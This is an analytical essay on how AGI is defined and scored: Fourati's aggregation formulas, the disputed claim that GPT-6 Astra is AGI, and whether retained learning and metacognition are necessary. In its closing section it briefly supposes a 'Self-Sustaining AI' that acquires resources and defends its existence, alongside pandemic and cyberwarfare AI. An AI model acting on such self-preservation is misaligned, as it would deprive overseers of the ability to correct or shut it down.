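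The geometric mean depends on proportional changes in scores, so going from 10% to 20% in one domain raises it by the same factor as going from 50% to 100% in another. In an ordinary average, the second improvement raises the result five times as much as the first. A developer trying to raise the average would therefore work on whatever was easiest to improve, while one trying to raise the geometric mean would usually start with the weakest domain.

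Fourati thought that the harmonic mean and the weakest score were too harsh to be useful by themselves, since they barely respond to progress elsewhere. He didn't settle on a single p, but averaged the results over every value from −1 to 1:

$$AGI_{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC is the area under the curve of M_p against p. Fourati used the first version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. GPT-5's score fell to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and nearly zero at p = −0.5. Its AUC was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

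To support these figures, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved isn't on the same scale as a combined score for ten abilities, and the puzzles don't test retention at all. Inkling 2 Small later scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that it could remember anything the next day.

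### A floor of one millionth

Without a floor, a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Fourati set the floor at 0.000001 and suggested seeing it as a minimum level of competence or as measurement noise. The choice makes a large difference. The table shows the results of his method for GPT-5's later scores, which add up to 57, and for a hypothetical model with the same scores except for 30% on storage.

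| Storage score | Average | Geometric mean | Fourati's combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with a floor of 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 0, with a floor of 0.01 | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 54% |

The first two rows describe the same model with the same test results. Changing the floor from one tiny number to another more than doubles the geometric mean and adds 13 points to the combined measure. Fourati correctly says that his floor is small enough not to affect the scores themselves, but it strongly affects the formula's result.

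The tests can't show which floor is right, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points. A model with a hundredth of the required storage ability would presumably get the same zero as one with a millionth. A floor of 0.05 would be just as consistent with the results and would put GPT-5's geometric mean at 45%.

The combined measure is less sensitive to a small floor than the geometric mean. It stays above about 21% however small the floor is, because the half of the curve where p is positive never falls close to zero. The geometric mean has no such lower limit, and it falls by about a fifth each time the floor is divided by ten. A larger floor would raise both measures considerably.

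The floor also affects how much a first improvement raises the grade. Fourati included a hypothetical successor with 30% for storage to show that fixing one serious weakness can help a great deal. He is probably right that going from remembering nothing to remembering something matters more than the 3 points it adds to the average. But the geometric mean rises by 39 points with his floor and by 15 with a floor of 0.01, so most of the 39-point rise comes from his choice of floor.

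The grade also depends on how finely a tester divides the abilities. In an appendix, Fourati applies the geometric mean within each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19%, purely because it failed the card-sorting test and got half marks for finding rules. If all five parts of the domain count equally, it falls to 5%. Auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. Fourati concludes that even 24% is optimistic, but these results also mean that a tester could lower the grade almost at will by splitting abilities until more zeros appear. Splitting a domain doesn't change an arithmetic mean as long as the parts keep the same total weight.

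### "AGI has arrived"

This matters mainly because people claim to have built an AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide for themselves. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing with the words quoted in its title.

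Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. OpenAI's official account had listed benchmark results and hadn't used the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips for Astra's training. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang plainly did, which is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

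Huang had also declared AGI in March, before Astra came out. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI might build a technology business worth $1 billion, Huang said it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't said the business had to stay that valuable. Kahn notes that in the same conversation, Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. A system could pass the billion-dollar test with one lucky product, even if it couldn't remember how it had made it.

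What Brockman meant by AGI is less clear. AGI Society found no particular definition in his statement, while The Next Web attributes to him OpenAI's phrase about systems that are generally smarter than humans. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. "Generally smarter" could mean either that a system has a high average or that it has no serious weaknesses.

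The AGI Society published its assessment of Astra on 10 September. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. OpenAI had reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of advanced mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society accepted these and other results as evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other dimensions. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

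One test in the comparison specifies how to combine its results. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This is a "most tasks" rule with an 80% pass mark, so no single task is compulsory.

### Experts with different rules

The experts who responded disagreed partly about Astra and partly about how much one weakness should count. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, and he still thinks it came with the first large language models. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that the level of intelligence is separate from generality. On this view Astra is an AGI, but so were models that made far more mistakes, so its launch was not a milestone.

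Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would count against AGI only under a fairly strict rule. If the rule requires only "most tasks", we should expect a few of them. Walsh also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because it is supposed to be general.

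Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher, raised an objection closer to Chollet's when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, instead of needing the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first of these points is a weak objection to human-level AI, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can would be impressive.

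Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim against. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the consultancy's standard for a first, "competent" stage of AGI. The standard relies on a 2025 definition with three parts: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Forrester reaches this conclusion even though it puts Astra just over the threshold for two of them and calls collaboration "the thin leg". It also acknowledges that what Astra learns "dies with the run", so its standard requires a system to acquire skills but not to retain them. This would be a problem for the shipping firm. It is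 also odd to call the first stage general, because it covers work within a specific domain under close supervision.

### GPT-6 Astra under each rule

Nobody has published Astra's scores in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but a few assumptions put limits on them. Suppose Astra does at least as well as GPT-5 in every domain, and stores nothing between sessions once testers switch off its notes. The lowest possible grades are then GPT-5's, and the highest are those of a system with full marks for everything except storage:

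| Rule | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 90% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 23% | 38% |
| Geometric mean, with Fourati's floor | 15% | 25% |
| Weakest score | 0% | 0% |

On these assumptions, Astra is not an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since it can't reach 100% however good it is at everything else. A system that is perfect except for its inability to retain what it learns is close to AGI by the average, but barely a third of the way there by Fourati's measure. If testers let Astra use its notes, as Burnell and colleagues probably would, these upper limits no longer apply, and the testers would have to run the storage tests to find out how much the notes improve its score.

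The claim is strongest under a definition that requires only "most tasks". It is probably true if that means a bare majority and the standard is the median skilled adult. Astra's results in mathematics, science, software and computer use cover much cognitive work, and some are far beyond what most skilled adults could manage. But benchmark percentages don't show how Astra ranks against people. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench could be better or worse than a typical office worker's score, and a proper grade would need results from skilled people on the same tasks.

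The claim becomes much less certain if the pass mark is higher or if metacognitive tasks are compulsory. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it can acquire a skill within a session. It tends to guess at facts it doesn't know, which suggests it may be poor at recognising when it needs help, though nobody has published a direct test of when it asks.

Nobody can confirm the claim under the ten-faculty rule yet. Confirming it would require results from both Astra and a representative sample of adults on tests of all ten faculties, and many of those tests didn't exist when the framework came out in March. Refuting it would take much less evidence, because one faculty clearly below the median is enough.

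A tester who wanted to challenge the claim could start with retention by teaching Astra a new procedure, giving it a week's worth of other work, and then testing it in a new session, once with its notes and once without. If most adults remembered the procedure and Astra didn't, even with its notes, that would be strong evidence against the claim under the ten-faculty rule, provided the tester scored new memories separately from old knowledge. In the average used by Hendrycks and colleagues, the same failure would lower Astra's score by one point.

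## Whether either criterion is necessary for general intelligence

If GPT-6 Astra forgot a new procedure within a week, people would disagree about whether that should disqualify it as a general intelligence, partly because an ability can be necessary in two ways. It may be part of what "general intelligence" means, or a system may need it in practice to match people on most tasks. Evidence can settle only the practical claim, and most of the better arguments on both sides are about that claim.

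### More tasks than anyone can prepare for

The argument that Morris and colleagues give for requiring learning has three steps:

1. A general system has to cope with most of the cognitive tasks that people can do, including tasks that don't exist yet.
2. Developers can't optimise a system in advance for every possible use.
3. So a general system must be able to learn new skills.

This also assumes that new tasks are often too unlike the old ones for existing skills to cover them. A system trained on the tariffs of 150 countries might need little more than the rates to handle another country's. Morris and colleagues themselves expect that at some point a system's undiscovered failures will be so specialised or unusual that they hardly matter in practice. If training alone could get a system that far, it wouldn't need to learn anything afterwards. But new regulations and new managers aren't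 unusual. Most jobs involve both sooner or later, so the assumption and the conclusion both seem right.

It only covers acquisition, though, so in-context learning would satisfy it without any retention.

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have a more ambitious argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised it in a notice about a talk by Javed: for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can't represent the best way to act. In steps:

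1. The world is far larger than any system in it.
2. So a system can only store an approximation of how to act well.
3. The most useful approximation depends on the part of the world the system is dealing with, which keeps changing.
4. So a system that keeps updating its approximation will do better than one that stops.

Suppose there are 10,000 tariff rules, a customs system can store 100, and each week's shipments involve a different 100. A fixed set of 100 rules would cover 1% of shipments on average. A system that replaces last week's rules with this week's could cover nearly all of the week's shipments by Friday, but it does well partly because forgetting the old rules makes room for the new ones. A world too large for a system to store is therefore a good reason to keep learning and to retain whatever will be useful again, but not to retain everything.

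*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothesis a mathematical form. Earlier versions limited the agent by hand, for example by capping what it could store. This paper instead treats the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one, like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white by fixed rules. However large the agent grows, the environment containing it is larger. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

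That result depends on what counts as doing well. The agent's goal is "interactivity", which means behaving in increasingly complex ways that are still predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that has stopped always scores zero. They have constructed a problem in which learning must never stop. This is useful for comparing learning methods, but they haven't shown that customs work is such a problem. Their definition of an agent also allows any internal state that the agent updates, so a file of notes seems to count.

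The big world hypothesis implies that a fixed system will do worse than an updated version of itself, but not that it will do worse than a person. A frozen system that knew 9,000 of the 10,000 rules, for example, would outperform a clerk who never stopped learning but could only keep 500 in mind.

Sutton would probably think that this misses the point. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and that it is odd for the field to need a special term for it. He estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have a stake in this, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) also defines intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist.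 If one accepts a definition like this, learning is necessary by definition, but someone who thinks that intelligence is doing many things well has been given no reason to accept it.

### An employee who never gets better

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made a more practical case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work. What bothered him more was that they stayed there. His argument is roughly:

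1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice.
2. Language models lose nearly all of this when a session ends.
3. So they can't replace most employees, even if they start out better than the average person.

He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel compares correcting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student leaves after the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. The comparison somewhat understates how much notes can teach, because text conveys physical skills badly, whereas firms teach a lot of customs work through manuals. Patel accepts that written summaries suit software engineering better than most fields,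 but even there he found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because its summary had left out the reason for it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that something other than difficulty learning on the job holds models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, models couldn't yet match people who had three hours for a task, and they usually failed because they were confused or bad at working independently. This was a good reply in 2025, but it gets weaker as models improve. Once a system is rarely confused, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will come from things it hasn't learned about the firm it works for.

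Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job is fundamentally different from existing training methods. His best guess was that people learn mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. If he is right, retained learning partly depends on metacognition, since a system that can't distinguish good results from bad ones can learn only when someone else judges them.

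In June 2025 Patel predicted a huge jump in the value of models once somebody solved continual learning, though he thought a broken early version would come first. By December he expected more gradual change, with partial solutions within a year, human-level learning perhaps five to ten years after that, and no runaway lead for the first lab to make progress. He still thought learning was essential. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would figure out how to build AGI. He also took the labs' practice of training models on specific office skills as a sign that the labs expected models to remain poor at learning on the job.

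Patel's argument is about what employers can use, so it doesn't show that a system must learn on the job to be general. In the June essay he even describes one coding agent as powered by "baby general intelligence". But the argument bears directly on definitions that refer to economically valuable work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, because a system that stays at 5 out of 10 won't outperform an employee who gets to 9.

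### Breadth without memory

On the other side, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, start from a different idea of what makes a system general:

1. A narrow system does a predetermined set of tasks, while a general one can also do tasks that its designers never envisaged.
2. The leading language models of 2023 were competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as one could pose it in words and measure the result.
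3. So those models were already general, whatever their flaws.

They compare the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than today's but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison helps their case because operators had to set ENIAC up by hand for each new program, and nobody treats its inability to program itself as a reason to deny that it was general-purpose.

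Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument still relies on learning. They call in-context learning an "especially meaningful meta-task" because it lets a model do anything a user can describe, not just what was in its training data. They therefore agree with Morris and colleagues that acquiring new skills matters, and differ mainly over whether anything more is needed. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of requests.

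One of those requests could be to handle the firm's declarations for a month and get better at them. A model with fixed weights and no notes would fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig might count this as another flaw, like inventing citations, and they say that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. But ordinary clerks improve over a month, so fixing this flaw can't require building one.

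In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego also concluded that current models are AGIs. According to Erika Johnson's article about the comment for the university, they define general intelligence as ability across many domains with real depth in each, and they infer it from increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and the last is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They think leading models meet the first two.

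Chen and his colleagues reject any requirement that individual people don't meet, such as perfection or mastery of every field. Johnson reports that they also complain that the industry demands things like "instant learning", which nobody expects of a person. The complaint is fair, but a retention test doesn't require instant learning. The shipping firm would be content with a system that took a month to learn the packaging rule, as a slow clerk might.

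Their first two levels also provide little evidence of retention, because a system can hold a conversation or solve an olympiad problem within one session. Johnson mentions a study in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time in a Turing test, but the conversations lasted five minutes, and a system can hold one that long without remembering any of it afterwards.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, objects that Chen and his colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI, a term with grander associations. This matters particularly for memory. Chen says that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do. But a person can be intelligent and still be unable to do much of what most people do, whereas AGI usually means matching people on most cognitive tasks.

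### People with amnesia

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Yet William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Cases like his suggest an argument against requiring retention:

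1. People with severe amnesia can't retain new facts or remember new events.
2. They are still generally intelligent.
3. So general intelligence doesn't require retention.

Cases of amnesia are good evidence that a person can be intelligent without forming new memories of facts and events, but they can't show that a person can be intelligent without retaining new skills, because amnesia can leave that ability intact. Cohen and Squire taught people with amnesia to read words in mirror writing. The patients improved as fast as people with normal memories and still had the skill three months later, although many of them didn't remember having practised it.

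A model with fixed weights and no notes retains neither memories of events nor skills gained through practice. A model with notes has nearly the reverse of Molaison's amnesia, because it can look up earlier events but doesn't become more fluent with practice. Molaison learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved from day to day without remembering the earlier sessions. He might also have made some progress on the saxophone, which the series of students in Patel's example could not.

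The amnesia argument also relies on the ambiguity between being intelligent and being as capable as most people. An IQ test lasts an hour or two and mostly supplies the information the test-taker needs. Molaison did well on such tests but depended on other people's care for the rest of his life. That doesn't show that he wasn't intelligent, but a system with his limitations would fail at many things that typical adults do. If AGI is defined as matching people, his case therefore supports requiring retained learning.

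The same reasoning would also imply that an AGI could do without language, which few people would accept. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose the ability to use words and still do mathematics or play chess.

### Retraining at intervals

If a system can't learn after release, its developers can train it further. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, suggested in reply to Patel that companies would do this every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. If this works, a system could arguably keep up with a changing world without being able to learn by itself.

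If a system is retrained every six months, a correction made on a random day waits three months on average before it can affect the weights. If it is retrained weekly, the average wait is three and a half days, and the context window could easily hold the correction until then. The shipping firm would find it hard to tell such a system apart from one that learned continuously.

But in that case the system has learned the rule and kept it, so weekly retraining meets the requirement and gives no reason to drop it. If graders judge only what a system can do, it shouldn't matter that the learning happened overnight.

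It does matter how much of the work people did. If engineers picked out the packaging rule, wrote the exercises and checked the results, they deserve much of the credit, as they would for the program that solves IQ questions in Chollet's example. Patel makes a similar point about his video editors, who got very good without anyone designing a training course for each part of their job. A fair test would therefore allow any retraining that happens automatically for every customer, but exclude help that engineers gave for this particular task. A system retrained only twice a year would rightly fail a one-month test, since a clerk would pass it.

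### Mistakes over a hundred steps

The usual case for requiring metacognition is reliability. To make this an argument about generality, one has to show that metacognition increases the number of tasks a system can do:

1. Many tasks that people do consist of a long series of steps, with nobody checking each one.
2. Every system gets some steps wrong.
3. So a system that never notices its mistakes will fail at many of these tasks.

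The ability to notice and correct mistakes can let a system usually complete a long task that it would otherwise usually fail. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the task about 37% of the time. If it also catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step and it completes the task about 90% of the time.

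However, a system that never notices a mistake but gets each step right 99.9% of the time does equally well. Accuracy can substitute for error-checking, so metacognition isn't strictly necessary for this kind of task. But an accurate system would still need to ask questions when an instruction is ambiguous, as with the two shipments of lamps. Morris and colleagues connect error-checking with asking when they say that knowing when to ask includes being aware of one's limits, both when predicting one's performance and when judging it afterwards.

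Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply to the *Nature* essay with evidence that current models fall short on metacognition. In one comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models tended to give confident ratings even when the material was marked as uncertain. The study dates from 2025, so later models may do better.

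AGI only has to match people, so the right standard for metacognition is how well people judge themselves, including their overconfidence. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1977 that even people who feel certain of an answer are wrong too often. Chen and his colleagues make a similar argument about hallucinations, since people have false memories and biases and nobody denies that they are intelligent. Human overconfidence is a good objection to requiring perfect calibration, but not to requiring metacognition, because a person can be too sure of most answers and still know which ones to look up.

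A system may also need self-knowledge more than a person does. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. A supervisor who has trained many clerks knows roughly where a new one will go wrong and can check that work. If a system's errors follow no familiar pattern, the supervisor depends much more on the system's own warnings.

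### A dilemma for separate requirements

Someone who thinks that generality is just a matter of doing enough tasks can put a more general objection to both criteria:

1. Lacking an ability either makes a system fail at some tasks that people can do, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, a good set of tasks will already include those failures, so a separate requirement adds nothing.
3. If it doesn't, the requirement penalises a system for how it works and not for what it can do.
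4. So there is never a good reason for a separate requirement.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly distinguish empirical from prescriptive criticisms. An empirical critic thinks a certain design won't work, and is refuted if a system with that design passes a well-made test. A prescriptive critic wants the system to pass the test and also to be built in a particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, somebody should improve the test.

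Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reject the idea that only behaviour counts, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell whether photographs contained people, even photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody infers from this that pigeons reason about people as we do. But a test can reveal the pigeons' limits, because they can't do much else with the concept. Similarly, in the news ratings, the models' verdicts agreed with people's but their confidence didn't, and a tester can measure both. These examples are better evidence that some tests are too narrow than that behaviour is the wrong thing to test.

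The dilemma does seem to count against requirements about mechanism. If a system with fixed weights and good notes does everything that a learning employee does, it is hard to see what it lacks. Burnell and colleagues could probably accept this. They say that some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to artificial systems, and they hypothesize that a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will make a system fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The hypothesis looks very plausible for learning and memory. It also looks plausible for metacognition, although a very accurate system would need less metacognition.

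### Failures that take weeks to appear

The dilemma's weak point is the claim that a set of tasks will already include the failures, which is true only if some of the tasks last long enough for the failures to occur.

Suppose two systems each process 1,000 declarations a week and get 20% wrong in the first week. One never improves, while the other halves its error rate every week. A test on the first afternoon can't distinguish them, but after four weeks the first has made 800 mistakes and the second 375. After a year the totals are 10,400 and about 400. Most benchmarks resemble the first-afternoon test, since they consist of separate problems that a system solves from a fresh start.

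Defenders of task tests can answer that longer tests would solve the problem without a new criterion. Logically they are right, because one can state the whole retention requirement as a task, such as "Learn our tariff and still apply it next month", without mentioning memory. On this view breadth, properly understood, already includes the requirement, because many of the things people do take weeks.

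In practice, though, testers don't include such tasks unless something reminds them to. Long tests are expensive, and developers may replace a model before a year-long test ends. A separate heading for retention makes the omission visible, even if it adds nothing to an ideal list of tasks. Separate scores also help explain why a system does badly in its third month.

Testers can shorten the wait to some extent by replaying a year of declarations in a few days, since a machine's memory doesn't fade with time alone. Corrections from people are harder to replay, because the clerk's recorded comments respond to an earlier system's mistakes and a new system will make different ones. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of the actual work before a firm relies on a system, and this seems especially true for learning on the job.

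### Proofs from a fresh start

Mathematics gives the best evidence of how much a system can do without long-term learning. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down language models' proofs. They cited mathematicians such as Terence Tao for the view that the proofs mostly reflected a rapid search through existing techniques, and added that some of Paul Erdős's problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

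The point about obscurity is out of date. In May, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 open problems most discussed in papers as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

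Some of this work clearly didn't depend on experience with earlier problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. The model presumably started each problem with only what training had put in its weights. So a system can do original research of the highest quality without retaining anything from one problem to the next. This also makes Patel's doubt about automated researchers less convincing than it was in December 2025, although building an AGI takes experiments as well as proofs.

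The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A context window of a million words and word fragments could hold only a small part of that, so the work must have relied heavily on files. This suggests that external memory can support very long projects, at least when every stored step is exact and a program can confirm it.

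Checking by computer also partly substitutes for metacognition. When a system submits a faulty step to Lean, it gets back an error, so it can find its mistakes without being good at judging its own confidence. Mathematical problems are also fully stated, while a customs clerk has to learn much of the job from one firm's habits and one supervisor's corrections. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that a system can do difficult intellectual work without long-term learning, but much weaker evidence about jobs in which nobody writes down the whole problem and no program can check the answer.

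### What the label is for

Whether a brilliant AI mathematician that forgets each problem should count as an AGI depends partly on why one wants to know. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, rather than a single capacity. If that is right, no fact about the world determines exactly which abilities the label "AGI" must include, and it makes sense to choose them according to the label's purpose.

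A strict definition of AGI could do harm if people used it to decide when AI had become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition is among the strictest, note that other strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. These include "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. Neither obviously needs to remember anything from one project to the next, so a government that waited for a system to pass a memory test before checking it for these abilities might well check too late.

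Other entries on the list depend more on retained learning. "Self-Sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, which would be difficult for a system that forgot each day's events. "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and would presumably have to learn on the job as they do. It is less clear whether "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research and development without people, would need retained learning. It might retain nothing itself but use its discoveries to train its successor.

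The order in which a system gains abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. They also think the ability to learn new skills could speed up progress towards the next level of AGI. This gives regulators a reason to track learning separately, whether or not the definition of AGI requires it.

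An employer such as the shipping firm would use the label to judge whether a system can take over a clerk's job. Its definition ought to include retention and knowing when to ask, because the firm will depend on both. A contract needs a condition that both sides can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check that, but the researchers point out that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.
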